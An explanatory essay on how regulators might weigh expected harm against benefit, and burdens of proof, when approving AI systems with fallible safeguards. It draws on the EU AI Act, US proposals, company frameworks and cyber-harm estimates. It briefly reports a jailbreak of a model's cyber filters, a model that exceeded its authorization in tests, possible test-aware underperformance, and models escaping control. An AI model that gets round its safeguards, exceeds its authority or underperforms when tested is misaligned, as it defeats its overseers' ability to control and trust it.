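# Expected harm and burdens of proof in approving AI systems whose safeguards may fail

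## The decision and the two ways of making it

Some AI systems can do serious harm as well as good. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them, but also criminals who want to exploit them. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to reduce the harm a system does, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, or monitoring. Safeguards sometimes fail, and a regulator must approve or refuse a system before anyone knows whether its safeguards will.

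Officials have two broad ways of deciding whether to approve a system. They can estimate how much harm to expect with the safeguard in place and weigh it against the benefit. Or they can ask whether someone has proved the system safe, or unsafe, to a set standard. The two methods often lead to the same verdict, but on some applications they lead to opposite verdicts from the same facts.

In the United States, developers mostly make these decisions themselves, but pressure on them to justify a release has grown. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an increasing focus over the last few years on showing that a highly capable system is safe enough to release, and notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead.

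In June 2026 the US government had to judge an imperfect safeguard at short notice. On June 9 the AI developer Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters, known as a jailbreak. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government acted because it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the company's models and misuse them. Anthropic disputed that a narrow potential jailbreak was cause to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

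The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the filter's success rate at over 99%, but this is the company's own figure and covers only the technique that the Amazon researchers had reported. The case was a suspension after release, but it required the same kind of judgment about the safeguard as an approval before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticizes the government for acting without a formal, binding framework or a legible process. Such a process would have to state what the official is comparing, which requires a few terms.

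### Harm, and what a safeguard leaves of it

Expected harm is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × its harm) + (probability of outcome 2 × its harm) + …

If a system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 50 million dollars and otherwise causes none, its expected harm is 5 million dollars. This is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by how likely each is; the actual loss will be either 50 million or nothing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and expected harm is one way to express that combination as a single number. Expected harm does not include benefits, which are considered afterwards, when somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

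Additional harm, which the literature also calls marginal risk, is the harm expected if the system is released minus the harm expected if it is not. Koessler and colleagues describe this kind of quantity when they imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon with a system's help. The Fable 5 dispute was partly about the same idea. Anthropic tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same software flaws that the jailbroken Fable 5 had found. If so, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do, however bad the flaws were. But Anthropic had the most to gain from this finding, and the finding concerns only one jailbreak. A different jailbreak might have given attackers abilities that no weaker model has.

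Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers should argue for the safety of their models, treats some residual risk as unavoidable because designers cannot remove every hazard. Someone, whom safety engineers call the risk owner, then has to either accept this risk or spend more to reduce it.

Residual risk is easy to confuse with additional harm. Suppose that swindlers using a public chatbot would take an expected 30 million dollars a year despite its filters, and that they would have taken 20 million of it with other tools if the chatbot had stayed off the market. The residual risk is an expected loss of 30 million dollars a year, and the additional harm is 10 million. A regulator who looks only at the residual risk blames the chatbot for 20 million dollars of fraud that would have happened anyway.

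Developers use both quantities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which calls for assessing the residual risk of severe harm from each planned release. The same framework also covers what the developer may do if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, the developer promises to check that its own response "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", which is a promise about additional harm. The baseline for that promise shifts with the rival's release, so the more dangerous the rival's system has already made the world, the less any further release adds.

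A regulator makes a false approval by approving a system that turns out to do more harm than good, and a false refusal by refusing a system that would have done more good than harm. These names are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", which writers on regulation often use, because the meaning of those labels depends on what the official is testing for. A wrongly blocked product is a false positive in a test for harm but a false negative in a test for safety.

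### Who has to prove it, and how well

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. An approval rule needs both, but people debating AI often conflate them, usually by saying who bears the burden without saying how strong the evidence must be.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has called for an approval system like the one for medicines. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he wants companies to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a product stays off the market if its tests are inconclusive. Placing the burden there does not settle how much proof is enough. A regulator who demands a 51% chance of safety and one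 who demands 99.9% could both claim to be doing what Hinton asks.

A draft bill from Anthropic would put the burden of proof on the government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the US Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt a release. If the evidence fell short, the release would go ahead. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* adds that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Those figures set how large the harm must be, but not how strong the evidence must be to persuade the judge or how probable the harm must be to count as a "risk".

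Lawmakers can also set the standard of proof separately from the burden of proof. One clause in a set of UK regulations, headed *Standard of proof*, makes "the balance of probabilities" (more likely than not) the standard for every decision under those regulations, without specifying who must do the proving.

A government can lower the standard of proof without shifting the burden. Oxera's *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime in the UK* (2021) describes a British plan to do this for mergers involving the most powerful digital firms. The competition authority would still have had to make the case for intervening, but it would have needed to show only a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition, rather than prove one on the balance of probabilities. In a report for the European Commission, Jacques Crémer and two colleagues suggested shifting the burden instead,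 so that in some digital markets a dominant firm would have to show that its conduct was good for competition.

### Two applications, two verdicts each

Merger control has also faced a version of the choice between weighing harm and requiring proof. The worry is that a large technology company will buy a start-up that might have grown into a rival. *Rebalancing the scales*, an article by the consultancy Frontier Economics, works through two hypothetical mergers. The first has a 60% chance of costing each consumer €10, and the second has a 10% chance of costing each consumer €100. An authority that may act only when harm is more likely than not can block the first but must allow the second, even though the expected cost per consumer is €6 for the first and €10 for the second.

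A panel led by the economist Jason Furman had proposed that the UK adopt a "balance of harms" test, which considers the size of a harm as well as its likelihood. As Frontier Economics interprets it, the test would justify blocking both mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority saw "practical challenges in applying this kind of test in a transparent and robust way", according to a letter quoted in Pinsent Masons' *CMA challenges call for new UK merger laws*.

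In the merger example, only one verdict depends on the method, and there is no figure for what consumers might gain. The two AI applications that follow include a benefit. All their figures are in US dollars, cover one year, and are invented.

Application A brings a benefit of 400 million. Its safeguard has a 90% chance of working, and if it fails the harm is 5 billion.

Application B brings the same benefit of 400 million. Its safeguard has a 40% chance of working, and if it fails, the harm is 500 million.

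In both applications a safeguard that works prevents all the harm. The benefit is the same whether or not the safeguard works, and it comes from the system with the safeguard switched on. A safeguard can reduce that benefit. Anthropic admits, for example, that its new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A refusal brings neither benefit nor harm, so expected harm and additional harm are equal here.

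Suppose first that the regulator approves any system that is more likely than not to be safe, where "safe" means that the safeguard works. The regulator then approves Application A, which has a 90% chance of being safe, and refuses Application B, which has a 40% chance.

Now suppose the regulator compares expected harm with benefit. To do this, it needs the failure probability, which is the probability that the safeguard does not prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. This is 10% for A and 60% for B.

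- For A, 10% of 5 billion is an expected harm of 500 million. The benefit is 400 million, so approval has an expected value of minus 100 million, and the regulator refuses.
- For B, 60% of 500 million is an expected harm of 300 million. The benefit is again 400 million, so approval has an expected value of plus 100 million, and the regulator approves.

| | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
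| Benefit | 400 million | 400 million |
| Chance that the safeguard works | 90% | 40% |
| Failure probability | 10% | 60% |
| Harm if the safeguard fails | 5 billion | 500 million |
| Expected harm | 500 million | 300 million |
| Benefit minus expected harm | −100 million | +100 million |
| Verdict if "more likely than not safe" is the test | Approve | Refuse |
| Verdict if expected harm is the test | Refuse | Approve |

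The two methods reach opposite verdicts on both systems, and moving the burden of proof to the regulator would not make them agree. If the regulator had to show that a system was more likely than not unsafe, it would still fail against A, which has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and succeed against B, which has a 60% chance. The burden makes no difference here because the probabilities are given, which leaves no gap in the evidence. If nobody had tested the safeguards, the burden would decide both applications. The regulator would refuse them if the developer bore the burden and approve them if the regulator bore it.

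Either verdict can be wrong. If the regulator approves a system and its safeguard fails, that is a false approval, with a net loss of 4.6 billion for A and 100 million for B. A false refusal gives up 400 million for either system.

Real applications do not come with figures like these. Frontier Economics points out that an authority may be unable to tell whether a start-up's chance of becoming highly successful is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and that the difference could change which decision is right. Anyone estimating the chance that a safeguard will fail faces the same problem.

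An official with a real application would begin with the law, which may already specify the test to apply. The official would then estimate the harm the system would do without its safeguard, and use test results to estimate the probability that the safeguard fails. With those numbers, the official can compare expected harm with a standard of proof, using a short formula for the chance of success at which approval and refusal are equally good. The official must also decide who has to produce the evidence. The official would next consider the hardest cases, in which the possible harm is catastrophic or the probabilities are unreliable. The last step is to choose between refusal, limited release and full approval, and to write down the rule for the next application.

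## Find out what test the law sets

The law seldom requires an official to approve an AI system before release. In the European Union, and in the American states with laws on the most capable models, the developer usually decides whether to release a system, and officials can step in later. An official looking for the legal test therefore has to ask what the developer had to show before releasing the system and what a government would have to show to stop it.

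Most of these tests don't specify how much risk is too much. Some include a figure for the size of the harm, but none of the tests in the table sets a maximum probability for the harm.

| Instrument | Who decides on release | Amount of harm stated | Probability stated | How an uncertain safeguard counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Usually the developer | None | None, but the developer must set thresholds for its tests | As part of the residual risk |
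| EU Code of Practice | The developer | None | None | Through a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | The developer publishes how it assesses its safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | The developer, unless a judge halts the release | The same figures | "Imminent" risk, with no percentage | Only through its effect on the risk |
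| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | It must reduce the risk "sufficiently" |

### What "acceptable" means in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect who gets a job, a place in education or a public service. Article 9 requires the developer to identify the system's risks, adopt measures against them and test the result. Paragraph 5 requires that the residual risk after those measures "is judged to be acceptable" (July 2026 text, European Commission's *Article 9* page).

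The Article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice, that will mostly be the developer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined drafts of the law in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* and explained that developers would by default certify their own systems against technical standards, with outside certification possible in some cases.

Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but lets them choose the thresholds. The developer of Application B, whose safeguard has a 40% chance of working, could set a pass mark of 35% and meet it. An official could object that 35% does not suit the purpose, but could not cite a figure in the Act to support the objection. The requirement does prevent a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results.

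Paragraph 3 narrows the test further by limiting the Article to risks that developers can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes grave risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which are arguably the best reason to refuse a system.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

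Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared two possible meanings of "acceptable". The Commission's original draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". A developer can always add one more measure, so the phrase doesn't establish when to stop. EU law on medical devices had already had the same problem. In 2010 the Commission objected to an industry standard that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The bodies that certify devices then complained of uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to do it in a separate document, so a rule that sounded strict had encouraged companies to hide the trade-off.

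The alternative is reasonableness, a concept from negligence law. To decide whether someone took reasonable care, a court considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favored the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) over weighing these factors equally. Under ALARP, a developer may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

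Suppose the developer of Application A could add a second filter that costs 60 million dollars a year and cuts the failure probability from 10% to 9%. With 5 billion dollars at stake, the filter would remove 50 million dollars of expected harm a year.

- If the developer must reduce risk as far as possible, it must add the filter, whatever the cost.
- If the developer only has to compare costs with benefits, it may skip the filter, because 60 million is more than 50 million.
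- Under ALARP the developer must add the filter, because 60 million is not grossly disproportionate to 50 million. It could probably skip a filter costing 2 billion.

Even with the filter, Application A has an expected harm of $450 million and a benefit of $400 million. In Fraser and Bello y Villarino's view, a system may be too risky for the good it does even if its developer has done everything feasible. So an official who took their approach could refuse Application A however diligent its developer had been.

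The main objection to a reasonableness test is that someone has to judge what is reasonable, and a company selling the system has an interest in judging leniently. Fraser and Bello y Villarino took this objection seriously, and wanted regulators to issue guidance and affected people to have a say. But they argued that the stricter phrase has the same problem, because developers and certifiers would interpret it by looking at what leading companies do. They gave the example of Google, which had openly announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

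Lawmakers settled between the two. The final Article requires developers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase close to one the European Parliament had proposed. But it omits the Parliament's proposals to require that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and to weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. Technical feasibility by itself does not depend on cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase would work only if other parts of the Article brought in reasonableness, and the final text has fewer such parts than the Parliament wanted. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* still connects "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP and to proportionality, so the more flexible reading has support, although the Article itself does not mention ALARP.

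This matters for Application B because the only case for approving it is that its benefit exceeds its expected harm. If the law does not let the official count the benefit, the official has to decide whether 300 million dollars of expected harm is acceptable in itself.

### Safety margins in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced of these, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

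Developers of such models do not need a licence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to a model or having it recalled. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request, or in some other way.

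Of all the instruments here, the Code deals most directly with safeguards that may fail. Companies that sign it accept the following procedure, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text:

1. Estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.
2. Define criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These are normally tiers based on what the model can do.
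3. Apply the criteria with a safety margin.
4. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again.

The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, and for tests that failed to reveal everything it can do. It also has to allow for uncertainty about the safeguards, and the Code gives the examples of people circumventing, deactivating or subverting them. So a developer who has signed the Code cannot simply treat the failure rate from its tests as the failure probability.

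The size of the margin can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the developer of Application B has set a limit on expected harm of $350 million a year. Its best estimate of the failure probability is 60%, which gives an expected harm of $300 million, so without a margin the system passes. If the developer allows for error by assuming 65%, the expected harm is $325 million and the system still passes. At 75%, it is $375 million and the system fails. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. The developer chooses both the limit and the margin, so it can offset a large margin by setting a high limit.

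The Code also allows developers to express a risk without numbers, as "moderate" or "critical", or as a combination such as an unlikely event with a high impact. Application A might then be rated "unlikely, high impact" and Application B "likely, moderate impact". These labels don't show that A has the larger expected harm, so whoever decides which combinations are acceptable may decide both applications without noticing this difference.

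The Code's documentation requirements are stronger. Before placing a model on the market, the developer must send a detailed justification for accepting the risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The justification must include the margins, the limitations of the safeguards, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. For example, a developer who relied on a 10% probability that a safeguard would fail would have to update the report after discovering a reliable way around it.

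In this sense the developer bears the burden of proof, since it has to show why the risk is acceptable. The drafters also endorsed the precautionary principle for systemic risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess, which suggests that missing evidence should count against a release. But the developer decides whether its own justification is good enough. Officials receive the reasoning and can challenge it, though the developer does not have to wait for their agreement before releasing the system.

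### American laws and proposals

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. New York's is the amended RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, and Illinois's is SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says these laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws of this kind let an official check whether a company has published its safety plan and kept to it, but they set no level of risk above which the official should refuse a system.

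California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or 1 billion dollars in damage. But the definition only determines which risks a large developer's published framework must address. A company that identifies such a risk and describes its safeguards honestly can still release the model. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have private bodies designated by the state certify developers. Certification would give a developer a defense in some lawsuits over harm.

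California's government has since proposed something closer to a power of refusal. A state report of November 16, 2026, covered in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, recommends letting officials halt a model at once if there is "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the halt would stay in force in the meantime. According to Al Bayan's *California Moves to Wrest the AI Off Switch from Companies*, officials would intervene only if the developer could not or would not deal with the danger itself. California does not have this power today and would need legislation to create it.

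"Compelling evidence" puts the burden on the state and sounds like a demanding standard of proof, but it is unclear what the evidence would have to prove about a safeguard. An official might have compelling evidence that Application A has a 10% probability of failure and still not know whether a 10% chance of disaster counts as the required "threat".

Anthropic's draft federal bill would set a narrower test than the summary figures suggest. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to act, and no other agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that Anthropic's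 underlying plan has a size limit. A company training very large models would fall under its rules only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its AI research budget exceeded $1 billion.

Suppose cyberattacks caused the harm in both invented applications. The government could not block Application B under this draft, because 500 million dollars of damage is below the limit, even if the safeguard were certain to fail or the system had no benefit. Application A is above the limit, so a judge could halt it, but only after deciding that a 10% chance of 5 billion dollars in damage is an imminent risk. Unlike this limit on the size of the harm, a limit on expected harm would count a fairly likely medium-sized loss as well as an unlikely huge one.

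The rival proposals in Congress would give the government broader powers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925 and says it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If "duty of care" has its usual legal meaning, it would bring in the negligence factors, including the cost of precautions, that Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended to the EU.

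The executive branch may already have created something like a licence without waiting for Congress. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) applies that label to a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The label may be too strong, because The Business Times reported the same month that the administration had rejected calls for more oversight. Either way, a developer cannot prepare evidence for a test it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the test consistently.

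### The tests companies set themselves

Developers make the first decision almost everywhere, so their own frameworks often matter more than the statutes. These frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do and used in place of a direct estimate of risk. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. The April 2025 edition requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a High model. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither invented application comes near this, since even Application A has only 5 billion dollars at stake. For harms that are large enough, the framework doesn't give a maximum acceptable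 probability that a safeguard will fail, so the decision depends on what the company means by "sufficiently". Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite these rules.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly requires the company to analyze how it has reduced the risks to a "manageable" level before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. "Manageable" has the same weakness as "acceptable" in the EU Act.

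Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops an earlier promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause may prevent little harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, but every company can make that argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause.

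On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's highest. It still released the model, starting two days later, but gave different people different levels of access. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

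OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The kind of danger may explain why this model fared worse than the previous one. A company worried that customers will misuse a model can choose its customers more carefully. That helps much less if the model itself exceeds its instructions, because it might do so for a trustworthy customer too.

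In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed moving the test earlier by requiring developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before a frontier training run may continue. The developer would then carry the burden of proof before it could test the final system or its safeguards.

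## Estimate the harm without the safeguard

Under any legal test, an official needs to know how much harm the system would do if its safeguard did nothing, because that determines how much harm the safeguard has to prevent. This figure is given for the two invented applications (5 billion dollars for Application A and 500 million for Application B), but a real official has to estimate it.

The usual way is to divide the harm into pathways, such as ransomware or fraud, and multiply three numbers for each one:

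expected harm on a pathway = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The official adds up the pathways, then subtracts the same sum for a world without the system:

additional harm = (sum over all pathways with the system) − (sum over all pathways without it)

Suppose the 5 billion dollars in Application A comes from two kinds of crime, over and above the crime that would happen anyway.

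| Pathway | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, without the system | 10,000 | 10% | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Ransomware, with the system | 15,000 | 20% | $2 million | $6 billion |
| Fraud, without the system | 1 million | 5% | $20,000 | $1 billion |
| Fraud, with the system | 2 million | 5% | $20,000 | $2 billion |

The total rises from 3 billion to 8 billion, so the additional harm is 5 billion. Separating the three numbers also helps in judging a safeguard. A cap on requests per customer might reduce the number of fraud attempts, but it would do little about a ransomware gang that needs only a few good answers.

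The estimate has to cover a stated period and kind of release. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, points out that the risk can change with the conditions of deployment even if the model stays the same.

### Six steps from a test score to a sum of money

The number of attacks an unreleased system will cause has to be estimated. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use cyberattacks to develop a six-step method for doing so.

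1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The categories they used as examples give 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, common in past incidents, or especially likely to benefit from AI. One scenario in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), is a ransomware attack on a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software.
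2. **Break each scenario into numbers.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage. If every step must succeed, the chances multiply. If any one of several independent routes will do, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that they all fail.
3. **Estimate the harm without AI.** This relies on crime statistics, incident reports and a review by someone who knows the field.
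4. **Choose indicators of what the AI can do.** Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A useful benchmark is relevant to the attack, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models still fail much of it.
5. **Estimate what the AI adds.** Experts consider a particular benchmark task and answer a question such as: if this is the hardest task the model can do, how likely is a criminal group using it to succeed at this step? They answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again, giving a best guess and a range.
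6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and recalculates the harm, which produces a range of totals.

The result is a claim such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90% confident that it will add more than 1 billion dollars a year in expected damage". An official can compare this estimate with a limit on expected damage, but can't do that with a test score alone.

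Murray and colleagues ran a small test of the third step. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

The fifth step is the weakest. Little data links benchmark scores to crimes, so this step relies mostly on the experts' judgment, and a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models instructed to act as cybersecurity experts. The models' trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

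Two simplifications probably make the totals too low. The calculation leaves out the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers, and it can miss rare, enormous losses, which Murray and colleagues would model separately. But the companion study calculates the added risk as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI, which may overstate the risk that a single new model adds.

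### A cyber estimate, worked through

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to estimate harm in dollars. It models the release of a system as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

The estimate starts with the harm from cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year worldwide. This figure comes from a 2026 study that scaled up crime surveys from the UK and the US and used spending on security as a further check. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.

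Anterola and colleagues then divided the 500 billion among ten pathways and estimated how many extra attacks the model would cause on each. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each success costs 4 million dollars, the added harm is 12 billion dollars a year. For phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), they assumed 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and a loss of 10,000 dollars per success, which adds 19.2 billion. The added harm across all ten pathways is 67.9 billion dollars a year if the model is open to the public.

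This total covers only the extra attempts. The general formula would also count any improvement in the attacks that criminals were already making. The assumed success rate goes up on six pathways, and if existing attacks on those pathways became as successful as the extra ones, the total would rise by another 96.5 billion, using the same figures.

Anterola and colleagues compare ways of releasing the model by multiplying the harm by an exposure figure. The figure is 1 for public access and 2 for publishing the model's weights, which are the numbers anyone would need to run and alter their own copy.

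| Release condition | Exposure relative to public access | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier varies with the attacker. A low-skilled criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but state hackers can pose as legitimate customers, so vetting reduces exposure to them much less.

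Anterola and colleagues next asked how far safeguards would have to cut exposure to keep the additional harm under 1 billion dollars a year. Dividing 1 billion by 67.9 billion gives about 1.5%, so exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A filter that cuts misuse in half would fall far short. The target depends heavily on the assumed cost of cybercrime. It would be about 7% if cybercrime costs 100 billion dollars a year and 0.7% if it costs 1 trillion. Only testing can show whether any real safeguard achieves such a reduction.

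Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are weak. They assumed the number of extra attacks, the division into pathways and the release multipliers, and they cite no measurements for the multipliers. They chose the pathway figures to add up to 500 billion. They also have two estimates of the success rate for skilled attacks on company networks. One is 60%, and the other, which they get by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, is 8.4%. They do not resolve the difference.

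The calculation also assumes that defensive uses of AI, such as repairing software flaws, prevent no harm. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks that need little skill, and Anterola and colleagues believe AI defenses are most mature against these. The total would fall to 30.7 billion if defenses prevented three-quarters of this harm, and to 18.25 billion if they prevented all of it.

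The 1 billion dollar limit comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to damage from a single incident. The 67.9 billion is an annual total, mostly from small crimes, so an AI model could cause many times 1 billion dollars in damage without causing any incident that meets the law's definition. Anterola and colleagues use the legal figure only for scale. They say their harm model should inform where to set capability thresholds, and they don't offer it as a rule for deciding releases.

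Their main conclusion, that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion in harm a year, is still fairly robust. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year and the model causes a tenth as many extra attacks as they assumed, the added harm would still be about $1.4 billion. The total would fall below $1 billion only if AI defenses were also strong. The figure for vetted customers is much less reliable, because it depends almost entirely on multipliers that nobody has measured.

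### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but declined to give a number. Researchers can observe attempts, successes and losses in cybercrime and use them to correct their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that estimates of all three are guesses.

The evidence on how much AI helps is also thin. In 2024, the research organization RAND compared teams planning an attack with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. The models it used are now old. Anthropic ran its own trials with newer models and scored the protocols people produced. Scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus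 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

Even good evidence about one stage of an attack would reveal little about the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection, and language models so far help most with the stages that require information. If an attacker already has a 90% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice on planning can raise the overall chance of success by at most a ninth of its current value. A physical stage with a 1% chance of success leaves far more room for improvement, but tests measure the physical stages least.

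This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may have several ways through a difficult stage. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. Assigning the whole stage a 10% chance would therefore understate the risk. Laboratory automation may also make the physical stages easier over time.

The lack of a number doesn't mean that the expected harm is zero or large. An official can still ask which stage the system makes easier and what evidence would show this, but can't honestly put a figure on the expected harm in the approval file.

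### Compared with what?

To subtract the harm that would happen anyway, an assessor must decide what the world would be like without the system. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. When a system takes over an existing job, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with the process it would replace.

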